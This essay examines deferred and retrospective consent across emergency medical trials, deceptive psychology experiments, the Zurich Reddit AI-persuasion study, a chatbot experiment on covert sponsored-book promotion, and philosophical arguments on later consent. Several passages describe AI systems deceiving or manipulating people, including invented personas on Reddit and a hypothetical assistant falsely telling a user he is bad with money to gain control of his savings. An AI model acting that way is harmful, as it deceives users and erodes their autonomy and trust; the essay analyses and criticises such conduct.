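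A trial can still show which of two treatments is better when some answers are missing. Suppose doctors give each treatment to 1,000 patients, and 100 die with one and 200 with the other. Suppose researchers then get consent for 62 percent of those who died and 78 percent of those who survived, roughly as in CATCH. They would see death rates of 8.1 and 16.6 percent instead of 10 and 20. The worse treatment would still look about twice as deadly, but the gap between the two would shrink from 10 percentage points to about 8.5. The comparison could be badly wrong if families were also less willing to answer after one treatment than the other. That doesn't seem to have happened in CATCH, where similar numbers of families in each catheter group didn't give consent.

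The same pattern appears in adults. *Deferred consent in emergency neurocritical research* describes two groups of patients with severe brain injuries, a third of whom died in hospital. Researchers were more likely to get deferred consent if the patient survived. Only five families refused, but researchers couldn't reach anyone who could decide for another 34 patients, so they needed the ethics board to waive consent.

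A company that judged its AI system's interventions by users' replies could make a similar mistake. If the system froze people's bank accounts, for example, those it hurt most might have lost access to the app that asked for their opinion. Ninety percent approval among those who replied would be very weak evidence of how the freeze affected those who couldn't. The company would need to find out what happened to everyone the system acted on, including people who never replied.

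Harron and colleagues suggest that ethics committees could let researchers use data they have already collected if their best efforts to get deferred consent fail. This would correct the death rate, but researchers would be using information about people who never agreed. That is easier to defend when researchers couldn't reach the family than when the family said no.

### What FEAST showed about confidence

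When a child goes into shock, too little blood reaches her organs. Doctors in wealthy countries routinely treated this with a bolus, a large amount of fluid delivered quickly into a vein. The FEAST trial tested boluses at six hospitals in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, in children with severe fever and signs of shock. Many parents could not give written consent beforehand because their child was too ill or they were too distressed.

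In those cases, staff gave the parents a short spoken explanation and asked for verbal assent, then asked for full written consent once the child was stable. If a child died before then, the ethics committees allowed the researchers to go without it. Unlike in CATCH, parents could refuse before the treatment began.

Parents and staff supported this arrangement in interviews that Furyk and colleagues' review summarises, partly because it caused little delay. But the researchers who did the interviews doubted that the verbal assent was valid, since parents in such distress might not understand the request or feel free to refuse it. Still, asking for assent let parents who were sure they didn't want the treatment stop it, which deferred consent alone doesn't allow.

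The main part of the trial enrolled 3,141 children. Within 48 hours, about 10.5 percent of those who got a bolus had died, compared with 7.3 percent of those who didn't. The trial stopped enrolling early.

Doctors had good reasons to expect boluses to help, and children often look better soon after getting one. The parents' later answers couldn't have revealed the mistake. A mother whose child recovered after a bolus might sincerely thank the doctors and agree to everything, with no way of knowing that the fluid had made her child's death more likely. The researchers found the harm only because they compared deaths among children who got boluses with deaths in a group that didn't.

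CRASH was similarly surprising because it found that early treatment with steroids increased deaths among patients with head injuries. Doctors had used steroids for these injuries for more than 30 years outside controlled trials. An AI system could be wrong about an intervention in the same way, even if it is confident and many users are grateful. Finding out whether it helps requires comparing its results with what happens when it doesn't intervene.

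### What it costs to wait for consent

Asking for consent first can also kill people. Roberts, Prieto-Merino and colleagues argued this in *Effect of consent rituals on mortality in emergency care research* (2011), using CRASH-2, a trial of tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding after injury. According to London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Red tape for clinical trial consent can be lethal, experts say* (2011), they estimated that about one-sixth of the patients missed the chance to benefit because of "consent rituals".

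Their reasoning assumes that getting consent delays treatment elsewhere by about as long as it did in the first CRASH trial, where the average delay was 1.2 hours. It also relies on their observation that tranexamic acid works less well the longer doctors wait. *Effects of tranexamic acid on death, disability, vascular occlusive events*, which describes a later trial, reports that the drug is unlikely to work if doctors start it more than three hours after the injury.

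The one-sixth is a share of patients, not deaths. *Tranexamic acid and trauma-induced coagulopathy* reports that in CRASH-2, which enrolled 20,211 people, 14.5 percent of those who got the drug died, compared with 16.0 percent of those who got a placebo. If a delay took away all of that average benefit, about 15 more people would die for every 1,000 who got the drug too late. The delay would cause no extra deaths among those who got the placebo, about half of the patients.

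T. L. Zutlevics, who chaired a hospital ethics committee in Australia, replied that the argument relies on hindsight. Researchers didn't know that tranexamic acid worked when they asked for consent, and if it had been harmful, the delay would have protected patients. Roberts and colleagues answered that a delay could hide harmful effects as well as helpful ones, and gave steroids as an example. Their reply shows that delay can spoil a trial either way, but it doesn't answer Zutlevics's point about lives lost, because patients who got a harmful drug later, or not at all, might have been better off.

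Epstein and Wilson (2011) agreed that emergency consent is often a ritual that does little for a patient's autonomy, but they worried that drug companies might take advantage if it were abandoned. Roberts and colleagues thought that ethics committees should protect patients from bad trials, instead of leaving this to seriously ill people and their distressed relatives. That answer depends on the committee being independent of whoever wants to act. Without such a committee, a flawed request for consent may be the only thing that slows a harmful intervention.

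### What patients, families and staff accept

Mahon, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Views on consent approaches used in emergency and critical care research*, reviewed 145 studies from 26 countries. Patients, families and staff mostly accepted deferred consent, though they preferred to have a relative decide beforehand if one was available. Research with no consent at all was much less popular. In most studies of people who had been in a trial with deferred consent, or had decided for someone who was, 61 to 100 percent found it acceptable, though many participants in one stroke trial disagreed with it.

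Patients' support for deferred consent depends on the risk. In *Trials using deferred consent in the emergency setting*, Fitzpatrick, Wood and Shepherd (2022) reviewed 27 studies of adults. In three low-risk trials, 73 to 95.6 percent of participants accepted deferred consent. In ESCAPE, which tested a procedure to remove clots from the brain after a stroke, 78 percent opposed the way they had been enrolled, although only 33 people answered the first survey. Parents in the CATCH trial accepted deferred consent for catheters that hospitals already used, but many were uneasy about using it to test new drugs.

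Support for deferred consent also depends on the outcome. Mahon and colleagues found that people viewed it more favourably if they or their relative had recovered well, or if they heard that the trial had succeeded, so these surveys partly measure relief.

Some people also misunderstood what they were accepting. Fitzpatrick and colleagues describe patients who assumed that doctors in a trial would give each person the most suitable treatment. Support for deferred consent fell considerably when researchers made clear that treatments would be assigned at random.

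Answers also depend on how the question is worded. Among participants in PAMPer, a trial of plasma during air transport, and their surrogates, about 90 percent were glad to have been enrolled, 88 percent accepted enrolment without consent in their own case, and 82 percent accepted it for the trial in general. In another American study, residents of whole buildings took part in a cardiac arrest trial that used a waiver of consent. They strongly supported the trial, but many strongly opposed waiving consent when asked about it. An AI company could get a more flattering answer by asking users whether they were glad about an outcome than by asking whether its system should have acted without permission.

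Staff opinions vary with experience. In Woolfall and colleagues' 2013 survey of 45 British doctors and nurses, those who had never used deferred consent feared that it would damage their relationship with parents, while those who had used it said that families responded well. The experienced group had seen real conversations with families, but they had also chosen to work on a trial that depended on those conversations. In a survey of 23,832 ambulance and other emergency medical staff, only 31 percent agreed that it is sometimes acceptable to enrol patients without consent.

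### Whose views are missing

Mahon and colleagues looked separately at groups that medical research often neglects and found no consensus. Some studies found that race made no difference, while others found less support among Black, Hispanic or Asian people. In one study, about 23 percent of Hispanic respondents accepted the US exception, compared with 58 percent of others. Most of this evidence comes from American community consultations, so it may not apply to deferred consent elsewhere.

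Differences between groups can also depend on the question. *Exploring the inclusion of under-served groups in trials methodology research* (Raven-Gregg and Shepherd, 2021) describes ESETT, an American trial of seizure drugs. Black and white participants were about equally glad to have been included, but more Black participants objected when asked whether it was acceptable to enrol them without permission.

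Raven-Gregg and Shepherd also criticise how researchers group people. One American survey combined 110 African Americans, 29 Hispanic people, 20 Native Americans and 9 Asian people into a single "non-white" category. An average for that category could hide strong objections in one of the four groups, especially since distrust of research has different causes in different communities.

Other people never got the chance to give an opinion. Most of the studies Mahon and colleagues reviewed included only English speakers or did not mention interpreters. In the few that reported how many people were excluded because of language, the figure was 3 to 14 percent. Hardly any reported arrangements for people who were deaf or blind or had trouble reading. Some deliberately excluded people with cognitive impairments. People in all these groups may find it especially hard to understand what someone has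 done to them or to object afterward.

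## Does telling people afterward repair a deception?

Psychologists sometimes mislead the people they study because people who knew the truth would behave differently. For example, a researcher who wants to see whether passers-by help a man who collapses can't tell them he is an actor until she debriefs them afterward. The passers-by may then have nothing left to decide, unlike parents asked for deferred consent.

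Debriefing should increase participants' understanding and "remove possible harmful effects of deception", according to a definition quoted in *Principle H*, Athabasca University's teaching page on research ethics. This means the researcher has to correct any false belief she planted and calm anyone she upset. Ethics rules also let some participants take back their data, which restores a little of the choice that the deception took away. A debriefing can achieve one of these aims and miss another. A participant may still be furious after learning exactly how the researcher fooled him, and someone who leaves cheerful may still half believe the lie.

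### What the rules require

The American Psychological Association (APA), the main professional body for psychologists in the United States, sets conditions for deception in research in its ethics code. The study must have significant scientific, educational or applied value, and there must be no feasible way to do it effectively without deception. Psychologists may not deceive people about research that they can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as feasible, preferably when the participant finishes and at the latest when data collection ends, and they must let participants withdraw their data.

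Data collection can go on for months after a person has taken part, so the code may leave her deceived for a long time. Researchers like this flexibility because early participants might otherwise warn later ones. The code even allows psychologists to delay or withhold information for scientific or humane reasons, if they take reasonable steps to reduce the risk of harm. For example, if researchers picked a volunteer because a test rated her as unusually lonely, she might be better off not hearing that.

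The code also allows something very close to deferred consent. When psychologists record people's voices or images in a deceptive study, they may wait until the debriefing to ask for consent to use the recordings, though that consent doesn't cover the deception itself.

The American Psychological Association (APA) is revising these rules. Its draft *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024) keeps early disclosure and the right to withdraw data. But it drops the requirement that a deceptive study's value be significant, and requires only that researchers can't achieve that value without deception. Taken literally, this would permit a trivial study as long as it required deception. The wording may still change, since the APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*, a conference programme, lists a discussion of the current draft by the drafting group in August 2026.

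The Common Rule, a US federal regulation, covers research on people that participating federal agencies conduct or support. It gives researchers two main ways to run a deceptive study. One is an exemption for brief, harmless and painless studies of adults, such as playing an online game or solving puzzles with noise in the background. If the study misleads people about its nature or purpose, the exemption applies only if they agreed beforehand to take part knowing they would be misled, according to *Exempt research*, the Social Security Administration's copy of the rule.

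*Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017), by SACHRP, a federal advisory committee on research protections, explains that such studies need so little review because the risk is low and asking for agreement in advance respects people's autonomy. So the exemption relies on prior consent to being misled, and it doesn't mention debriefing.

The other way is for a review board to waive or alter consent under the same minimal-risk conditions that some emergency researchers use. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) requires that participants be given information afterward only "whenever appropriate", so a board can decide that a debriefing isn't appropriate. The waiver conditions also don't include a right to withdraw data.

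A board that alters consent requirements without waiving them must still ensure that people get the information a reasonable person would want before deciding. This requirement is hard to reconcile with lying to them about anything important. The board can avoid the conflict by waiving consent entirely, which oddly leaves participants with fewer guarantees.

Neither set of rules allows a good debriefing to make up for a bad study. Under the APA code, a psychologist must establish that the deception is justified before she deceives anyone, and she must also explain it kindly afterward.

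### Milgram and the repair of distress

In 1961 and 1962, Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, told volunteers they were helping him study memory. Each volunteer was told to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, making each shock stronger than the last, on a machine marked up to 450 volts. The other man was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the first version Milgram published, 26 of 40 men went to the highest setting.

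Many of the men in Milgram's obedience experiment were extremely upset. *Behavioral study of obedience* lists "profuse sweating, trembling, and stuttering" as typical reactions, along with nervous laughter that in some men became uncontrollable seizures. Milgram also describes taking steps to ensure that each man left the laboratory in a state of well-being, including a friendly reconciliation with the supposed victim.

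Milgram later asked his participants how they felt about having taken part. Discover's *Seven Things You Didn't Know About Stanley Milgram* reports that 43 percent were very glad, 40 percent were glad, and only 1.3 percent were sorry or very sorry. Those who had obeyed gave much the same answers as those who had refused. Milgram reported that 92 percent of the participants returned the questionnaire, so missing answers can't explain much of the result, as they could in many surveys of deferred consent.

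Diana Baumrind, another psychologist, thought that no such result could settle the matter. Baumrind (1964), in *Some thoughts on ethics of research*, argued that a participant has a right to expect the psychologist to care about his welfare. She thought the most lasting harm came from experiments in which people lost their dignity, self-esteem or trust in rational authority, and that these needed the most careful repair, if researchers should run them at all. Open University's *The case against Milgram* notes that she began with a dilemma for every research psychologist, who must weigh his career and scientific interests against the interests of the people he studies. He faces the same dilemma when he writes the debriefing.

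Milgram replied that he hadn't set out to cause stress. According to a Macmillan textbook, he thought his results disturbed people more than his methods did, and he asked who would have objected if everyone had stopped at the first sign of the victim's discomfort. The people he asked to predict the outcome did expect hardly anyone to continue to the end, but that defends only the earliest sessions. After watching a few men tremble and stutter, Milgram could reasonably expect the next ones to do the same, and he went on to test hundreds more.

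He defended that decision too, writing in 1964 that momentary excitement is not the same as harm and that he had continued partly because the participants strongly endorsed the experiment. He was treating approval from people he had already deceived as a reason to deceive others who hadn't given theirs. The questionnaire also can't have been the basis for his decision, because he sent it out after the experiments were over.

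The Australian psychologist and writer Gina Perry went through Milgram's papers at Yale for *Behind the Shock Machine* (2012) and found that most participants had gone home without learning that the shocks were fake. Many found out months later from a written report, and some waited nearly a year. Milgram wanted to keep the secret from spreading around New Haven, where he was still recruiting. Perry's findings contradict the usual story, which Discover repeats, that he told people the truth straight after each session.

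His own published account is compatible with this. He wrote that all participants learned, at the very least, that the victim hadn't received dangerous shocks. A man told only that would still believe he had hurt someone who was begging him to stop. One participant wrote that he had checked the death notices in the local paper for two weeks, in case he had helped to kill the other man.

Perry's findings change what the survey can show. Participants received Milgram's written report and the questionnaire in the same follow-up, so someone who had worried for months that he had injured a stranger gave his opinion soon after learning that he hadn't. He may well have been glad, but being glad is not the same as consenting. Some of his gladness was also probably relief, which the survey can't separate from approval of the experiment.

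Milgram saw a deeper problem with his participants' answers. He suspected that "the same mechanisms that allow the subject to perform the act" also led him to justify it afterward. A man who had obeyed because a scientist was in charge could later approve of the experiment for the same reason. If so, the experiment had helped produce the approval that participants later gave it.

According to *Baumrind’s Reflections on Her Landmark Ethical Analysis of Milgram’s Obedience Experiments* (2013), Baumrind still objected to the deception fifty years later, particularly when Milgram was asking for consent, and still thought it likely that he had done lasting harm to at least some participants. The survey doesn't rule out such harm. Among the hundreds who replied, 1.3 percent is about ten people, and others may have been glad overall but still suffered.

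Damage to trust can also outlast a good debriefing. Epley and Huff (1998), in *Suspicion, Affective Response, and Educational Benefit as a Result of Deception in Psychology Research*, found that students who learned of a deception reported little distress but were more suspicious of later experiments, even after three months. Their suspicion was reasonable because a psychologist had lied to them, so a debriefing can't remove it without misleading them again.

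### Beliefs that survive the correction

People can keep believing something after they learn that the evidence for it was made up. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) showed this in *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception*. They asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and then gave them false scores, such as 24 or 10 right out of 25. The researchers then explained that they had assigned the scores at random before the students started.

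After the explanation, students who had received high scores still rated themselves better at the task than students who had received low scores rated themselves. In a second experiment, other students watched the whole procedure, including the debriefing, and they too kept their first impression of the ability of the person being tested.

A fuller debriefing worked better. The researchers told some students about perseverance, explaining how a false score can leave an impression that remains even after people learn the score was false. This generally removed the students' mistaken views of themselves.

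This is probably because people look for explanations of what they hear. A student with a high score may remember that friends often confide in her and decide that she must be good at reading people. After the researcher withdraws the score, the memory still seems to support that conclusion. Anderson, Lepper and Ross tested this in *Perseverance of Social Theories* (1980), using case histories which suggested that risk-takers made either better or worse firefighters than cautious people. Participants went on believing whichever link they had read about after learning that the cases were fictitious. The results suggested that working out an explanation for the link helped the belief persist.

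Later research has found several ways to make a correction more effective. *The Perseverance Effect in the Debriefing Paradigm* (McFarland, Cheam and Buehler, 2007) reports that telling people the test was bogus, as well as the score, eliminated the perseverance effect. A student who hears only that her score was false can still assume that the test measures a real ability and wonder how she did. She has much less reason to wonder if she knows the test was bogus too.

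Researchers can also weaken false memories. Oeberst, Wachendörfer and colleagues (2021), in *Rich False Memories of Autobiographical Events Can Be Reversed*, worked with students' parents to suggest to them plausible childhood events that had never happened. After three interviews, the rate of false memories was 27 percent with mild suggestion and 56 percent with heavy suggestion. When the researchers then warned the students that memories can come from family stories or repeated interviews, the rates fell to about 15 and 25 percent, roughly where they had been in the first interview. A year after a full debriefing, the rate was 5 percent.

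So planted beliefs can mostly be removed, but it took the researchers much more than a single sentence admitting to the deception. They knew exactly which memories were false, used warnings designed for the purpose, and followed the students for a year.

*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 experimental studies, with 6,527 participants in total. On average, corrections removed most of the effect of false information but left a small part of it. The results suggest that corrections work less well when the original source was credible, when people have heard the claim several times, or when the correction comes late, and that they work better when they come from whoever spread the false claim.

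An AI assistant could easily mislead its user under the conditions that make a later correction weak. Suppose an assistant tells a man several times over a month that he is bad with money, so that he will let it manage his savings, and later admits that it had no basis for saying so. By then he may have recalled late bills and foolish purchases from the past ten years that seem to support the claim. To undo the damage, the assistant would have to explain why he might still feel that he is bad with money and help him reassess the evidence. It would also help if someone else checked whether his opinion of himself had recovered, because the assistant has already misled him.

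### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over four months in 2024 and 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted 1,783 comments there from AI accounts to test whether a language model could change people's minds. The forum banned AI-generated comments, and its members didn't know they were in an experiment. The researchers told the moderators afterward, and the moderators told the members in April 2025.

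Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reports that the accounts used invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a second model first guessed the other person's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts. The researchers reported in a draft of their results that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones.

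A university ethics committee had reviewed the plan in 2024 and called it exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. But the advice wasn't binding, unlike a US review board's decision on an emergency trial. The researchers broke the forum's rule on AI comments and told members nothing until the experiment was over.

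The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule but defended the study, saying that telling people about the AI would have made it unfeasible, that they had checked every comment by hand for harm, and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rule. Their first point has some merit. If researchers tell people that a comment comes from an AI, they can't measure how persuasive it would be to people who don't know, which matters because dishonest users of AI are unlikely to disclose it.

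But there were other ways to study AI persuasion. Retraction Watch reports that OpenAI tested its models on a downloaded copy of posts from the same forum, without experimenting on members. The moderators also said they were happy to help researchers who approached them beforehand. These alternatives might have produced less realistic results, but the researchers could have recruited people who agreed in advance to some deception. And the need for secrecy doesn't explain why an AI had to claim to be a rape victim. Checking each comment for harm also left the judgement to people who wanted the experiment to go ahead.

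The moderators' announcement drew about 1,500 comments, many of them about trust. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert, who directs a research group on online communities at Cornell University, argued that the experiment had harmed the forum, because members might no longer trust that they were talking to people. One moderator objected that the researchers hadn't asked first and had manipulated members when they could have observed them instead.

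The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. At first it refused, saying it had formally warned the lead researcher but that the project had produced important insights, the risks were minimal, and suppressing the results would be disproportionate. As criticism grew, the researchers decided not to publish. The university said its ethics committee would be stricter in future and would consult online communities before such experiments.

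Telling the members did some good, because the moderators listed the AI accounts and anyone who saw the announcement could check whether she had argued with one. But a member who had changed her mind because of a supposed rape victim's story might keep her new opinion after learning that the story was invented, as the students kept the opinions they had formed from their false scores. The announcement also caused distress, since most members had felt nothing unusual until then. An experiment that looks harmless can therefore become harmful when people find out about it. That doesn't count in favour of secrecy, because the members were upset about a real deception.

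The members could also refuse very little by the time they were told. Their protests may have stopped the paper, much as parents in a trial can have their child's data removed, but they couldn't take back what they had told the supposed victims and counsellors. Not publishing also had a downside, because the public lost evidence about how easily AI can change opinions, and the members had been deceived for nothing.

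A Facebook study gave people even less. For a week in January 2012, the company reduced the number of positive or negative posts that 689,003 users saw, to find out whether emotions spread online. *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported that people who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand words they wrote. The paper treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Users could learn of the experiment only when the results came out, more than two years later, and were never told individually whether they had been in it. The journal later published an expression of concern about consent and the lack of a chance to opt out. The effect was tiny, but the company learned that from the study, so it can't have been the reason for thinking it safe not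 to ask users first.

### Choosing again after a chatbot's sales pitch

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, early 2026) describes an experiment that let people reconsider after they learned that an AI had steered them. The researchers asked 2,012 people who regularly read e-books to pick a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. They randomly chose a fifth of the books shown to each person and marked them "sponsored". Some people used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running one of five leading models of the time.

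The five conditions were a search page and four versions of a chatbot. The search page and the first chatbot both put sponsored books at the top, and the first chatbot described every book neutrally. The second tried hard to persuade people to choose sponsored books. The third did so openly, with a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book. The fourth had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

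After choosing a book, each person could keep it or take a dollar instead. The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and offered the same choice again.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Kept the book before debriefing | Kept it after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 33.1% | 31.8% | −1.2 |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 30.3% | 27.0% | −3.2 |
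| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 37.6% | 32.4% | −5.2 |
| Persuasive chatbot with labels | 55.5% | 38.8% | 33.8% | −5.0 |
| Secretly persuasive chatbot | 40.7% | 38.2% | 33.0% | −5.2 |

The persuasive chatbot nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. Only 22 percent of its users reported any bias, as did 15 percent of those using the secretly persuasive version. Warnings and labels made people more likely to notice the bias, but 55.5 percent still chose a sponsored book, and the difference from the unlabelled version was not statistically significant.

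The debriefing had a much smaller effect than the persuasion. After people learned the truth, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion conditions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had produced "genuine conviction", because most people who had kept their book still wanted it after the debriefing.

The 5 points understate the reaction, because more than 60 percent of the people in these conditions had already taken the dollar and had no book to give up. Of the roughly 152 people who had kept a book after talking to the unlabelled version of the openly persuasive chatbot, 26 gave it up when they learned the truth, or about one in six. On the search page, 10 of about 133 did, or one in 13. Some people also switched from the dollar to the book, so part of this switching is ordinary wavering. These figures also include people who had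 chosen a book that nobody was promoting and had less reason to feel manipulated.

The people who kept their books may really have endorsed their choices. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random from titles that matched each person's request, so a promoted book was probably about as good as the others. People who talked to a persuasive chatbot were about as confident that their book suited them as people who used the search page. A reader could reasonably think, "I see that the chatbot was pushing this one, but it still looks good." In that case, the debriefing gave her the missing information and she made up her own mind.

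The other possibility is that the chatbot's influence lasted after the disclosure. The persuasive chatbots praised sponsored books, but they also played down the alternatives by adding warnings or describing them in a few flat words. Participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbots did this more. When the researchers later revealed which books were sponsored, a participant could discount the praise for the book she had chosen. But she might still think the others were dull, just as the students in the 1975 experiment kept their impressions after learning that the scores were false.

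The second decision can't show which explanation is right, because people couldn't choose a different book. Someone who now suspected she would have preferred another title could only keep the one she had or take a dollar. She might have kept it because she endorsed her choice, or just because she thought any decent book was worth more than a dollar.

People who had seen a warning and labels already knew that the chatbot was promoting certain books, yet after the debriefing about as many of them changed their minds as in the other persuasion conditions. This is also hard to explain if people were simply weighing new information. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels but didn't take them into account when they judged the chatbot's advice. They may have learned only from the full debriefing that the conversation itself had been an attempt to manipulate them. Some may also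 have given up their books out of annoyance, without thinking any worse of the books.

Everyone in this experiment had agreed beforehand to take part in studies involving deception, which nobody on r/changemyview had done. That makes the experiment much easier to justify, but it may make its participants more forgiving than ordinary shoppers. They also had little at stake. A person might react quite differently if she learned that a chatbot had steered her toward a loan or a medical treatment.

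A better test would let people choose again after the debriefing from the whole list of books, with neutral descriptions, and compare their choices with those of people whom no chatbot had tried to persuade. If those who had talked to the persuasive chatbot still chose the sponsored books more often, its influence would have survived the debriefing, even if they sincerely said that the choice was their own. If they did not, the debriefing would have given them back a real choice, provided the chatbot had changed only their opinion of the books and not what they like to read.

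## Can consent given afterward make the earlier act permissible?

Parents make their children eat vegetables and go to bed, often over protests, and many expect the children to agree one day that this was right. In 1972 the philosopher Gerald Dworkin suggested that this expectation helps to justify what parents do. Paternalism means interfering with someone's freedom for her own good, and in a passage that Chwang quotes, Dworkin described parental paternalism as "a wager by the parent on the child's subsequent recognition" that the restrictions were wise. He also thought that this "future-oriented consent" limits parents, since it counts against restrictions that a child would never come to accept.

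Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, remarked that Dworkin hadn't developed his own suggestion, and built a general theory of justified paternalism on actual consent. Coercing a person for her own good appears to violate her right to be left alone, and Carter argued that her consent can remove this problem, even if she gives it afterward. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, sets out the core of Carter's condition before attacking it. The person must explicitly consent before or after the act, or be disposed to consent afterward if asked or given relevant information.

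The part of the condition about being disposed to consent helps with people who are never asked. A walker pulled back from an unsafe bridge may be ready to approve as soon as he hears about the bridge. But if nobody tells him, he hasn't approved of anything, so this part of the condition brings back hypothetical consent, although Carter wanted to rely on actual consent.

By 2009 most philosophers mentioned retrospective consent only to dismiss it. Chwang tried to revive it, partly because he thought it might justify emergency research without appealing to paternalism or hypothetical consent. If he is right, parents who signed the CATCH form could in principle have approved the catheter already in their child's vein, as well as the blood samples still to come. He argues that every objection to later consent applies equally to prior consent. Since everyone accepts that prior consent works,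 he concludes that none of the objections is decisive.

### Giving up a right that someone has already violated

If a stranger crosses a woman's garden on Monday and she tells him on Tuesday that it was fine, she still had a right on Monday to keep him out. Van De Veer's main objection is that a person has a right until she gives it up, so giving it up on Tuesday comes too late to make Monday's crossing permissible. According to Chwang, Van De Veer finds it "surpassingly mysterious" how later consent could remove the earlier right, and wonders whether it would require causes that work backward in time.

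Chwang replies that consent given afterward isn't mysterious if all consent rests on not minding, since people can stop minding something, or decide that they don't mind it, after it has happened. A person must consider the act and reach that attitude, because having no opinion doesn't count. If she does, her consent should have the same force after the act as it would have had before.

Chwang distinguishes later consent from gratitude because earlier writers had confused the two, which made later consent look worse than it is. Van De Veer, for example, imagines a gang that knocks out a traveller, who then misses a plane that explodes and kills everyone on board. The traveller is glad to be alive, but that hardly makes the attack permissible. Chwang agrees. The traveller, like the owner of the bag with the scorpion in it, can be grateful and still demand compensation, so his gratitude isn't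 consent.

Husak gives a less violent example in *Paternalism and Consent*. A man's wife leaves him and breaks his heart, but he later marries someone he loves more and now thinks his first wife did him a favour. If the division of their property depended on whether he had agreed to the separation, she couldn't argue that his present happiness amounts to consent. Chwang could accept this too, as long as the man still thinks he has a claim against her.

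So Chwang can use the distinction to avoid many of the usual counterexamples, but it doesn't fully answer Van De Veer. He can agree that people often don't mind things afterward and still ask how an attitude that begins on Tuesday could affect what the stranger was allowed to do on Monday.

Chwang answers with a comparison to a bank loan. A borrower can get money today because she will repay it later. He sees nothing mysterious in this, and thinks a rescuer could likewise have the power to act today because of consent that will come tomorrow. But a bank lends because it expects repayment. If the borrower dies the next morning, the bank loses its money, but we still think she had the power to borrow it. The comparison therefore supports acting on a good forecast of consent better than it supports the idea that later consent can make an earlier act permissible.

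### People who die before they can answer

Van De Veer also points out that a person may be hit by lightning or a car before she can say whether she approves. If permission depends on her answer, whether the rescuer acted rightly depends on a later accident that had nothing to do with him.

Chwang replies that we can judge an act by how it turned out or by what the person acting could reasonably expect. If someone rescues a drowning child who grows up to be a mass murderer, the rescue was a mistake by the first standard but right by the second. Chwang doesn't choose between these standards, but he insists on using the same one for prior and later consent.

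If whether an act is permissible depends on the facts, accidents can undermine prior consent too. Someone might forge a patient's agreement so well that her surgeon operates in good faith even though she had refused. If it depends on what the person acting could reasonably expect, the surgeon did nothing wrong, and neither did a rescuer who had excellent reason to expect approval from someone who then died. Chwang says that on either standard, either both prior and later consent can make an act permissible or neither can.

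Each standard in this reply causes trouble for him. Suppose the CATCH researchers had asked two mothers whether they minded that a sealed envelope had decided which catheter their child got. One says she doesn't mind and the other is furious. If permissibility depends on the facts, the staff acted permissibly toward the first family and wronged the second, although they did the same thing for the same reasons and couldn't have told the families apart. A permission like that doesn't help anyone decide what to do. Husak makes this complaint about Dworkin's wager, since a father who asks whether to withhold his son's ice cream isn't helped by being told that he will find out in twenty years.

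Judging by reasonable expectations gives the father some guidance. But Chwang accepts that, on this standard, "consent conveys no power at all", because the authority comes from the justified expectation of consent. The later consent therefore doesn't make the act permissible, and a defender of this standard still has to explain why predicting it would. Prior consent also has a practical advantage, because a surgeon can usually check whether the patient has agreed, while someone who relies on later consent can only predict it.

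Husak thinks consent given afterward is irrelevant to whether the earlier act was justified. If a bus kills a four-year-old before he is old enough to judge his father's rule about vegetables, the rule was still justified. This is because the interference was minor, the aim was clearly valuable, the method was likely to work, the boy was badly placed to decide about his diet, and his father was the right person to step in. Husak treats these conditions as matters of degree and isn't sure the last one is needed.

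Objecting afterward may also not change whether the earlier act was permissible. According to The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, if a walker is pulled off the unsafe bridge and later condemns the person who did it, his objection doesn't make the interference wrong, provided that nobody knew at the time that he would object. But once he objects, it is wrong to keep holding him back. The US rule on emergency research is similar. A patient who objects on waking can leave the trial, but her objection doesn't show that the researchers were wrong to enrol her.

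In *Monstrous Impersonation*, Pope (2005) reaches a similar conclusion about laws that restrict people's voluntary choices for their own good. He argues that attempts to justify such laws by consent are "torn between incoherence and lacking moral force", and that even the best of these attempts depend on the good the law does. He would prefer lawmakers to admit this and openly weigh that good against the loss of liberty. His advice seems sound for anyone who acts on people without asking them. A company that says its users will consent later may mean that it thinks it is doing them good, and that claim is easier to check.

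### Answers that change, and answers that someone has planted

People also change their minds. The philosopher Tziporah Kasachkoff asked what happens if someone comes to be grateful for an interference and later regrets it. Chwang replies that people waver before an act too. He considers following whatever the person said last before the act, but rejects this rule because she may have said no yesterday while sober and yes just now while drunk. He mentions Joel Feinberg's suggestion that the most voluntary decision should count, but admits that this is hard to apply. He leaves the problem open for both consent given before an act and consent given afterward.

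If a patient keeps wavering before an operation, the surgeon can wait, and if she never settles, he can choose not to operate. But once he has operated, she could keep changing her mind for the rest of her life, approving at 30, objecting at 45 and approving again at 60. If her attitude decides whether the operation was permissible, nobody can be sure of the answer while she is alive.

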